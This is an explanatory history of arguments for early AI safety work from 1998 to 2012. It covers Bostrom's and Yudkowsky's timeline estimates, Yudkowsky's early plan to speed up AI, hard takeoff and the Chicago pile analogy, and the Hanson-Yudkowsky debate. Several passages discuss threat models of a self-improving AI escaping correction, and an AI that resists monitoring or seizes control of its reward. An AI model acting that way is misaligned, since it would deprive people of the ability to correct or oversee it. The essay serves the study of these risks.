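# Arguing for urgent AI safety work under uncertain or distant timelines, 1998 to 2012

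## Who argued for early work on AI safety, and what did they believe about dates?

Between 1998 and 2012 a small group of writers, most of them connected with the nonprofit Singularity Institute or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that people should immediately start work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, and the superintelligence they expected to follow it. Nobody at the time knew how to build either. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

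The group gave four main reasons for starting early: a theory of safe AI would take a long time to develop, AI might arrive with little warning, a careless project might build it first, and the stakes were very large. None of these reasons included a specific year, although people usually justify urgent work by pointing to a deadline. The members' guesses about when AI would arrive ranged widely, and some declined to guess.

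### People and institutions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The group used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. MIRI writes in its own history that its original goal was to accelerate progress towards such intelligence, and that Yudkowsky came to see only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem.

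Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years it had three salaried research staff besides the director and did a good deal of work on the ethics of human enhancement. AI was among the dangers that worried its members most, but it became central to their academic research only around 2010, after Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and found that the chapter on AI was outgrowing the rest. For most of the period, then, the Singularity Institute was the organization that made early AI safety its main work.

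The Oxford and California circles were closely connected. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), traces many of the ideas Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published back to the extropians mailing list, a discussion group that started in 1991. The Oxford institute also helped start the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there grew into LessWrong, the community forum he opened in 2009. Agreement between Oxford and California therefore may not amount to two independent opinions.

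Four people who arrived later also matter for the argument. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, researchers at the Institute, worked with Yudkowsky on its most compact statement of the case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). Shulman had also written guest posts for the online debate in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson on how quickly an AI could improve itself. Hanson, an economist, was the group's most persistent friendly critic. Muehlhauser came to the Institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, was a donor. Over the winter of 2010–11 he and Edwin Evans matched gifts to the Institute up to $125,000, and a few months later he defended its work in correspondence with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

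### The basic concepts

The group's oldest idea came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1959 and named it the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed would be better designers still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought this beyond question. Yudkowsky and his co-authors were more guarded in 2010. They wrote that each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest ones come first, so returns may diminish. They still expected rapid improvement, partly because a surplus of cheap hardware might already exist when the right software was developed.

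A seed AI is a program meant to start this process. It begins below human level, and its makers build it to understand and improve its own design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a hard takeoff as an AI's passage from human-equivalent intelligence or below to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". He thought a very rapid takeoff was both the most likely course of events and the most dangerous.

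Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity. In 2001 he defined the field by behaviour, as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The 2010 definition emphasises lasting benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". An AI that rewrites itself might make a million successive changes to its code, and every one must avoid catastrophe. The 2010 text illustrates the hoped-for solution with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. Likewise, an AI that truly had good goals and could foresee the effects of its own changes should protect those goals.

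Together, these ideas make timing a problem. If a hard takeoff is possible, people may have no chance to correct the goals of the first self-improving AI once the takeoff starts, so the theory has to be ready beforehand.

### What they believed about dates

Bostrom's 1998 paper contains the most explicit estimate. He made a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, based on separate estimates for hardware and software.

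To estimate the hardware needed, he calculated how much computing the brain does. It has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5 × 10³ synapses each, and each synapse carries some 10² signals a second at 5 bits a signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by extrapolating from the retina. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about six doublings short of Moravec's figure. If computing power doubled every twelve to eighteen months, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024, though AI laboratories might wait up to ten years longer for comparable equipment.

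Bostrom's estimate for software was much less certain. He supposed that in about fifteen years neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's learning rules and initial wiring for programmers to copy them, but he called that figure "a wild guess".

In a postscript from October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, well inside the predicted window, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he still saw no major breakthrough, and he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. He presented this as a clarification, saying that in 1998 he had outlined "the case for" an early date without denying that there was also a case against it. It is hard to say how far his belief had moved, because the original paper attached no overall probability to its date.

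Meanwhile, Bostrom (2000) made a more modest argument in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He conceded that the history of AI was full of broken promises and that people might never build human-level AI. But he wrote that anyone planning for 2050 who simply assumed there would be no human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Hardware equal to the brain would almost certainly exist well before then, and nobody had a rigorous way to predict when the software would arrive, including people who felt sure it was very distant. A reader can accept this argument without thinking AI by 2050 is likely, as long as they admit that they cannot rule it out.

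Yudkowsky's position changed more. His plans from around 2000 had target dates of 2005 and 2010, but the Institute opened its 2010 paper by saying that it "doesn't know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur". A critic might call this a retreat, since the passing of a target date could no longer refute the argument, and that criticism has some merit. But without a date, the case for early work also needed some further reason why the work could not wait until people knew more.

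### "Is Concern Premature?"

The 2010 paper addresses the obvious objection in a one-paragraph section. Yudkowsky and his co-authors grant the sceptic's premise that nobody knows how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, so nobody can be very confident that it will arrive in the next few decades. But they point out that, for the same reason, nobody can rule out unforeseen advances.

The paper next considers the record of failed predictions, the best known of which were made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding event of the field. It responds that these errors "do not guarantee that AI will never succeed". This is true, but it does not answer the sceptic's best argument, which is that a field that has repeatedly erred in the same direction should move its estimates later. A person can accept that argument without thinking that AI will never come.

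Bostrom had offered a stronger reply in 1998. He argued that the failures happened because AI researchers had been stuck for decades with machines of about insect-level power, and that better hardware was removing this limit. If hardware was the only cause, the old failures tell us little about the future. By 2010, however, Yudkowsky and his colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and would need new insight. If so, faster computers do not remove the main cause of the earlier failures, and the bad record is still some reason for doubt.

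They wanted readers to weigh the repeated discoveries that AI is harder than expected together with the signs of progress. They listed advantages that earlier researchers had lacked: better algorithms, rising industrial spending on research, hardware fast enough for demanding methods, enormous datasets, and findings from neuroscience. These advantages are grounds for expecting faster progress than before, but they don't show how much progress is still needed.

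Independent evidence on forecasting supports agnosticism about when AI will arrive more than it supports any date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast in both groups put AI 15 to 25 years away. Bostrom's estimate of fifteen years for the neuroscience resembles these forecasts. If experts cannot predict when AI will arrive, that is also a reason to doubt an expert who is sure it is a century away.

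The section concludes only that, given the stakes and the uncertainty about timing, it seems best "to allow for the possibility of medium-term AI development in our ...". It does not define "medium-term" or put a probability on it. An argument Yudkowsky made in 2001 about the power and speed of AI also gives safety planners a reason to consider dates earlier than the one they think most likely. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is being conservative if they assume half the expected traffic, while the bridge's engineer is being conservative if they assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly in heavy trucks. Similarly, an investor in AI does well to assume that it will come late, and a safety planner to assume that it will come early. Yudkowsky also recognized that one can choose assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. A planner who assumes that AI will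 arrive next year has almost nothing useful left to do, which is perhaps why the 2010 paper recommends allowing for medium-term development.

Good had already made this argument in 1970. Muehlhauser's history quotes him as saying that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon is small, the consequences would be so enormous that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility". Good hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980 and wanted an association to hold it. His example suggests both the appeal of the argument and a weakness. A small chance of early arrival is enough to justify discussion, which costs little. A research institute costs more, and because the argument works equally well in 1970 and in 2010, a donor cannot use it alone to decide how much to spend in either year.

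### Arrival date, warning time and lead time

There is also a gap in the argument. Suppose that AI may well arrive in the medium term. It still does not follow that work on safety must begin now, since people could wait for clear signs that AI is close and begin then. To see what would rule this out, it helps to separate three quantities:

- the arrival date, A, when advanced AI comes into existence;
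- the warning time, W, the years between clear signs that it is close and its arrival;
- the lead time, L, the years of work needed before a safety method is ready to use.

This scheme is a reconstruction, since neither Bostrom nor the Institute's writers set out their case in these terms. Each part needs examining separately.

Whatever the arrival date of AI, safety work can wait for signs that it is coming only if the warning time between those signs and its arrival is at least as long as the lead time the work needs. Suppose the lead time is twenty years and the warning time is five. If AI arrives in 2030, people who wait for signs begin in 2025 and finish in 2045, fifteen years late. If it arrives in 2060, they begin in 2055 and are again fifteen years late.

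If safety work needs a twenty-year lead time, someone certain that AI will arrive in 2060 can wait until 2040 to start, without watching for signs. The Institute's argument depends on its admission that it did not know when AI would arrive, because people without a date cannot plan this way. If warning is also short, they cannot wait for signs either, but they can compare the risks of starting at different times. Starting in 2010 would be too late if AI arrived before 2030, and waiting until 2020 would add every scenario in which it arrived between 2030 and 2040. How much that delay matters depends on the probability one gives to AI arriving in those ten years, so the argument still depends on beliefs about dates.

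The model is crude in at least two ways. It treats warning time as a single number, although people may disagree about what counts as a clear sign, or see one and be slow to act. Warning time is also distinct from the speed of takeoff, since a hard takeoff could follow decades of visible progress or hardly any. Second, the model assumes a fixed lead time, which may be wrong. Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote in 2010 that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI drew closer. If so, work that would take twenty years if begun early might take fewer if begun late. In response, they favoured work whose benefits would compound over time, such as early theory, models of the risks, and better forecasting methods.

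## Why did urgency at first mean building AI sooner?

The first detailed plan from this circle treated urgency as a reason to build AI faster. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how a small group of programmers could start an AI industry and have a seed AI running within about ten years. According to Timelines, supporters on a mailing list first heard of the plan in September 1999. Version 1.0 is dated 1 January 2000, about seven months before the Singularity Institute was founded. Yudkowsky told readers he assumed they already knew that superhuman AI would be a good thing, and he did not argue for that view in the plan.

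Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI to be built before molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology for building objects atom by atom, including weapons and copies of the machinery itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had made the idea widely known in the 1980s. Yudkowsky expected powerful organizations to rush to its military uses, and he saw a significant chance that the resulting war would kill everyone. He thought a superhuman AI could prevent this by developing nanotechnology itself within days or weeks, then using it to disable nuclear weapons and stop people from destroying one another.

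### A target date of 2010

Yudkowsky proposed finishing by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wrote that this was "not the most likely date" and called it the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. Such a deadline depends on when the threat will arrive rather than on how long the work will take.

To find his deadline, he compared forecasts of when several technologies would each arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others came first and sped it up. He estimated 2020 for AI. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015, then adjusted for other experts' guesses and later developments. This gave him a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, with even odds by 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then led him to move the even-odds date to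 2010 or earlier.

Without intervention, then, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought a determined effort could close that gap, because AI was comparatively easy to invest in. He had no such hope for uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, which he forecast for 2040. The plan depended mainly on the forecast for nanotechnology, so someone who thought AI by 2010 very unlikely could still accept 2010 as the target.

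These figures also explain why he wrote that people could count neither on finishing by 2005 nor on delaying until 2020. He did not expect his first AI software to have many users for about four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic, and he hoped to do the rest of the work in another six. His estimate left at most a 5% chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2020. Yet he also called it "equally possible" that both fields would develop at a more relaxed rate, which is hard to reconcile with that 5% unless the relaxed rate was still quite fast.

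If nanotechnology had even odds of arriving by 2010, an AI finished in 2010 had about a 50% chance of coming too late. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere in the document that the real deadline might be closer to 2005, and he planned for missing it. One plan was to design self-sustaining survival stations in space. Another, which he considered the most effective single preparation, was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and run it once nanotechnology supplied computers powerful enough for sheer search to make up for its lack of intelligence.

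He was still thinking in deadlines a year later. In an early 2001 mailing-list message, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he wrote that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. He now asked by what date he needed to do something to get it done before the Singularity, whereas he used to wonder how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security.

### Deaths from delay

Yudkowsky's other reason for haste was that people were dying in the meantime. In the plan, his account of the AI's success ends with a halt to the world's deaths, which he put at 150,000 a day. At that rate, about 55 million people would die during each year of delay, and about 550 million in the ten years from 2010 to 2020.

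Deaths accumulate steadily, so each day sooner that AI arrives is worth about the same, whatever the state of nanotechnology and whether AI is ten years away or a hundred. A deadline is different, because missing it by a day may lose everything and beating it by five years may gain nothing extra. The argument from deaths requires no estimate of dates, but it holds only if people can bring AI's arrival forward and the AI saves lives.

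Yudkowsky ranked the danger of extinction above these deaths. In his advice for the case where nanotechnology comes first, he wrote that preserving the human species had to take priority over saving individuals, including himself. Even counting only the six billion people then alive supports that order, since 150,000 deaths a day would take about 110 years to reach that number.

Many years later, Yudkowsky and a co-author replied to the argument from daily deaths in a page titled *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, where Yudkowsky recalled having been an "accelerationist" for several years. They accept that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence were safe, but reply that an unsafe one would kill the same sick and dying people, along with everybody else. They add that medical research can continue without superintelligence.

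### Why he did not fear the AI itself

Neither reason for speed makes sense unless the AI is good for people. Around 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building superintelligence that seemed to settle this, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero and no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. People could therefore act as if life had a meaning, even though they didn't know what it was. Philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, so finding it required a more intelligent mind. Anyone who objected that this mind would wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that wiping out humanity was right, or that nothing was right, in which case there was no reason against building it.

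The reply to the objector mistakenly leaves out a third possibility, that the AI works out what people mean by "right" but has no motive to act on it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had assumed, without thinking to state it, that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it.

Yudkowsky wanted to build AI quickly before he thought there was a deadline. He recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) that in 1997 or 1998 he joined a debate about whether defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. He argued that it would not, and noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake. He then decided to go at full speed on AI to beat nanotechnology. He had already been planning to go at full speed, "with a different reason". This history is grounds for suspicion, since someone who keeps a conclusion while replacing the reasons for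 it may not be testing the conclusion, but it does not show that the new reason was bad.

Even in 2000 he paid some attention to the AI's goals. The plan called for a provisional goal system in the second major version of his AI software. The third version was to have almost all the precautions people would want in a real AI, in case it took off unexpectedly.

### From speed to safety

In *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Institute published in June 2001, Yudkowsky discussed such precautions at nearly book length. He held that they become necessary once an AI can make real-world plans. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it might work very well in the short term but would fail completely later. The Institute's accompanying guidelines included design features that builders might need in the near future to keep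 early systems compatible with later ones.

In the plan, the deadline was a year by which the AI had to exist, so speed helped meet it. In the 2001 text, safety features have to be ready by a certain stage of development, and a faster project reaches that stage sooner. But Yudkowsky had not turned against AI development. In the table of contents, he marked regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus.

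In his later accounts, Yudkowsky places the decisive change after this. He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that in 2001 he saw Friendly AI as something to do "just to be sure". He thought that someone who didn't know whether a design would be friendly should choose another that they knew would be. But he was unsure whether a superintelligence could pursue a worthless goal, such as turning everything within its reach into paperclips.

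He changed his mind when he arrived at the general idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and a device in a science-fiction story he was writing gave him a third example. He now pictured an AI as a model that links actions to outcomes, plus a function that ranks those outcomes. Programmers could choose any ranking, and the AI would steer towards the highest-ranked outcome. He concluded that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled its surroundings with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

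Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this realization to late 2002. As a result, he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code, which he describes as very damaging to one's status among people who want to build AGI. He also reread his careful arguments for continuing at full speed. He had claimed to account for the risk of a fundamental mistake, and he now saw that the risk he had been willing to run would have killed him.

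Yudkowsky recorded these memories about six years later and warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. The documents of 2000 and 2001 fit the outline of his account, but they suggest that his concern for safety grew more gradually than a single awakening would imply. He also continued to feel pressed for time. A reader of the 2008 post quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence, but thought society was not attentive enough to support it while "Moore's Law goes on ticking" and computing power steadily grew.

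### The premise that changed

Yudkowsky still believed, as he had in 2000, that the whole future was at stake, that other dangers existed, and that there might be little time. But he no longer believed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good without special effort. A small model, which is a reconstruction with invented numbers, shows why this change was enough to reverse the conclusion.

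Let q be the chance that AI arrives before nanotechnology. Let f be the chance that things go well if AI comes first, and s the chance that they go well if nanotechnology comes first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

q × f + (1 − q) × s.

Suppose s is 0.5 and haste raises q from 0.2 to 0.6. If every superintelligence is good (f = 1), haste raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 80%. But if f is 0.8 for a careful project and 0.3 for a hurried one, haste lowers the chance from 56% to 38%.

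Even if speed has no effect on f, coming first helps only when f is greater than s. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, writing that outcompeting other risks becomes relevant only when you can provide a better outcome. He was replying to the AI researcher Shane Legg, who doubted that a project that put safety first could win a race.

But the model does not support everything Yudkowsky concluded. He wrote that the only thing that could have saved his younger self was refusing to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe. If nanotechnology were almost certain to destroy humanity soon, a 30% chance with a hurried AI would be better than almost none, and refusing would be a mistake. Shulman, more moderate in the same discussion, said it was "not wrong" in principle to cut precautions in order to beat something worse, but that the argument goes wrong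 when people use it in a biased way. Yudkowsky did this when he used nanotechnology to defend a plan he already had.

### What the deadline required of nanotechnology

The deadline argument also assumes that nanotechnology would arrive before AI would arrive unaided, and that disaster would follow before anyone could build AI. It further assumes that people can speed up AI without speeding up nanotechnology by as much.

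Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture how quickly nanotechnology would lead to war. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through, or of how long the software for each would take to develop. He relied partly on a comparison with nuclear weapons. He thought their built-in limitations had made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack those limitations. Speeding up AI without also speeding up nanotechnology might have been difficult, because the cheaper programming and much more powerful computers he wanted could have helped the designers of both. He also rejected slowing nanotechnology down directly, because he held that attempts to suppress a technology only do more damage.

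The arrival date is the easiest of these to check now. In a 2005 column published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, specialists in nanotechnology still described general-purpose molecular manufacturing as a future technology. It had not arrived by 2010, or by 2020, the end of Yudkowsky's 95% range. The passing of 2010 therefore counts against his estimate for nanotechnology, which was never his forecast for AI.

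If nanotechnology is late, AI will probably come first whether or not its developers hurry. Suppose haste raises q, the probability that AI comes first, only from 0.95 to 0.99. Hurrying then adds two percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, instead of twenty, for someone who believes that every superintelligence is good, and the daily deaths become the main reason left to hurry. If someone instead thinks that haste lowers f, the probability that a superintelligence is good, from 0.8 to 0.3, hurrying cuts the chance of a good outcome from about 79% to 30%.

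Yudkowsky could not have known in 2000 that nanotechnology would be late. But as long as he believed that superintelligence would be good in any case, he had little reason to worry about misjudging its timing, because on that view building AI too early would have had almost no downside.

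## Could advanced AI arrive with too little warning?

By the end of 2002, Yudkowsky believed that people needed a theory of Friendly AI before anyone built a self-improving machine. In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that they could not count on seeing advanced AI coming decades ahead. If they could count on that warning, they could wait for it before starting work on the theory.

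The chapter makes two separate claims: that someone may create AI without anyone having warning far in advance, and that AI, once created, may improve too fast for people to correct it. The first claim concerns the warning time W. The second concerns the correction time C, the years between the arrival of advanced AI and the point at which people can no longer change its goals. People can safely wait for signs only if W + C is at least as long as the lead time L.

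Suppose again that the lead time is twenty years and the warning comes five years ahead. If the AI takes off within days, people who wait for signs finish about fifteen years late. If it stays near human level for another twenty years, they finish in time. They also finish in time if they get twenty-five years' warning, even if the AI takes off in a week. So the case against waiting depends on both a short warning and a fast takeoff, unless the lead time is very long.

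### Why there might be no distant warning

Yudkowsky argued that if an AI can make a sudden, large leap in intelligence, it is a mistake, perhaps a suicidal one, to put off worrying about Friendly AI because AI does not exist yet. He presented the claim that advanced AI could arrive with little warning as a consequence of the claim that it could improve suddenly. But people might expect a machine for decades before it improves overnight. His support for the claim about warning is a separate premise, that past technological revolutions usually did not "telegraph themselves to people alive at the time".

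His example was nuclear power. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". At the time, physicists needed hours or weeks to split a handful of nuclei. Nine years later, a team under Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

This case shows that a confident denial from an eminent expert is weak evidence, but it less clearly shows a lack of warning. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, so specialists had about four years' notice of the chain reaction, though that is still much less than a twenty-year lead time. The bigger problem is that this is a single case, which Yudkowsky picked because the expert underestimated what was possible, as his argument required. The best-known errors in AI, such as those made for the Dartmouth conference, overestimated how quickly progress would come.

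Yudkowsky's better reasons for expecting little warning were specific to AI. A country that wants a nuclear weapon has to build large installations to enrich uranium, and other countries can see them. He thought people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, since computers were already everywhere. Outsiders can plot hardware progress on a graph, but they can't do the same for progress in understanding intelligence, so they hear less about it.

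People might also fail to recognize the signs. They tend to treat a village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, although they are close together on any scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI could climb most of that wider scale while everyone still called it dumb, then cross the small human range in a month or so. Yudkowsky doubted this exact scenario because he did not expect such steady progress. But he noted that people stop calling something "AI" as soon as a machine can do it, which encourages them to procrastinate.

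### The Chicago pile

Fermi's experiment was also Yudkowsky's main illustration of the second claim. Workers stacked graphite and uranium in layers in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

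On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod in stages. The radiation rose after each early stage and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep rising, which it did.

Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. First, the speed of AI research is a poor guide to the speed of an AI. Physicists took years to build the pile, but once built, it ran on the timescale of nuclear reactions. Second, a self-improvement that triggers 1.0006 further improvements on average is hugely different from one that triggers 0.9994.

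If one improvement triggers k more, each of those triggers k more, and so on, the total number of improvements is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. When k is 0.9994, this total never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, but when k is 1.0006, it grows without limit.

| Rounds | Total improvements if k = 0.9994 | Total improvements if k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 752 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 1,663 | about 670,000 |
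| Without end | 1,667 | unlimited |

After 1,000 rounds the two processes are still within a factor of two of each other. The gap becomes enormous only after many thousands of rounds, and the arithmetic does not include the length of a round. When k is 1.0006, the number of new improvements per round doubles about every 1,156 rounds, which is 19 minutes if a round takes a second and 96 years if it takes a month.

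In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examined a neglected quantity he calls the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. He proved that if improvement comes in discrete steps, growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, no matter how much each step adds. Some loops in AI development, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

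The chain reaction in the Chicago pile grew slowly enough for the team to watch it and stop it. In a blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the reaction had a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes. At that rate, a round of fission lasted about a tenth of a second on average, because some neutrons emerge only after a delay. With a slightly higher k, the team would not have had time to stop the reaction. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the margin between the pile's threshold and an explosion at about 0.65%.

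The analogy shows that a steady build-up can cause a sudden change, but not that self-improving AI has a k near 1, or that k would stay above 1 if it got there. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. An AI can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, so it has to invent a new one each time, and it may run out of good ideas. If k starts at 1.05 and falls by 0.01 every round, the number of new improvements per round peaks at only 16% above its starting level, then falls to zero.

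The pile is also an odd example of an event without warning, since Fermi had predicted the threshold to within one layer. A threshold can be seen coming before anyone crosses it. The formula above gives a total of 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999, so a physicist who kept measuring would notice the pile approaching the critical point. The public had no warning because the project was a wartime secret.

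In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the process beforehand, and they think nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. This is a better argument for expecting little warning than the one in the 2008 chapter, because developers who have no theory of where the threshold lies might cross it without knowing.

### Large jumps as the cautious assumption

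Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. Natural selection had acted on human ancestors at a more or less steady rate for millions of years, yet people went from caves to skyscrapers within a few tens of thousands of years. A promising AI prototype might also attract $100 million in investment and suddenly run on a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted this would make it anywhere near a thousand times as intelligent, but he had little confidence in that doubt because he could not support it with a calculation.

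In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a glut of hardware was possible, which could also leave too little warning. People could use the extra hardware to run many copies of the first capable AI at high speed. An AI with humanlike research ability might then reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. If AI arrives later, people will have more years to prepare, but the glut will also have more years to grow, so they may have less time to correct the AI once it arrives.

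In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming that an AI could make arbitrarily large jumps. He thought such jumps were probable, he considered the assumption conservative, and he wanted to discourage people from proposing to build AI they did not really understand. Only the first reason bears on whether jumps will happen. The other two are reasons to adopt the assumption when designing an AI. A design that is safe under this assumption cannot depend on programmers monitoring the AI against its will or keeping control of a button that rewards it. He also said he would demand a plan that still worked if an AI stayed near human level for years, where slow improvement was the more dangerous case.

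The assumption is less obviously cautious as a guide to overall strategy. In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, which Yudkowsky posted in December 2008, a reader named Phil gave an example. Suppose there is a 90% chance of an almost hopeless situation and a 10% chance of one that people would otherwise survive. A strategy that gives them a 1% chance of survival in the first situation but makes the second deadly adds 0.9 percentage points to their overall chance of survival and subtracts 10. Preparing only for the fastest takeoff could be a mistake of this kind. Doing some early theoretical work probably would not be, since it need not make a slow takeoff more dangerous.

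### Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog exchange from late 2008 and some later material. "Foom" was their word for extremely rapid self-improvement. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, keeping the improvements private until it can suddenly move into most industries and dominate them. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

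Hanson thought the closest real case was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 they publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

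Hanson added that information leaks out, so competitors can copy the best of one another's work and the leader's advantage shrinks. He thought this was why farming and industry had spread with much less inequality between winners and losers than earlier transitions, and he expected that to continue.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools could not redesign the human brain, which did most of the inventing. Similarly, evolution had kept producing better animals while its basic process of mutation and selection hardly changed. But an AI able to rewrite its own program would improve the process that was making the improvements. He therefore thought that past growth, in either biology or the economy, was a poor guide to what such an AI would do.

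Hanson did not think that the ability to rewrite oneself brought the wisdom to do it well. He also tested Yudkowsky's view against history. He reasoned that if changes to the process of invention matter most, they should coincide with the largest accelerations in growth, but he found it implausible that writing had caused farming. Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to make such predictions, since a better way of inventing things need not show up directly in population or output. That reply is fair, but it leaves his theory with less supporting evidence.

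In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that a slow takeoff was unlikely. If a fixed process makes improvements at a constant rate m, capability y grows linearly, y = mt. If the rate of improvement is proportional to capability, dy/dt = my, and growth is exponential. He argued that a system with this kind of feedback should either fizzle out or improve explosively ("go foom"). He compared a gentle takeoff to flying through a keyhole, because it would require diminishing returns to be exactly right.

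A commenter objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. This seems right. If time is in years, an m of 0.07 means that capability doubles about every ten years, and an m of 253 means that it doubles every day. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires some further reason to think that the values in between are unlikely. He replied to a similar complaint from Phil that one can judge a keyhole to be small without predicting a path exactly, but their disagreement was about the keyhole's size.

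A hard takeoff could also come after a long warning. Suppose capability, y, starts at 1 and follows a more explosive equation, dy/dt = 0.05y². It doubles in the first ten years, again in the next five, and again in the next two and a half, then reaches infinity in year twenty. Observers would see a decade of moderate progress first. Yudkowsky expected the real foom to begin when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a leading AI textbook. Phil pointed out that this might give people years or decades of warning.

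### What gradual progress would change

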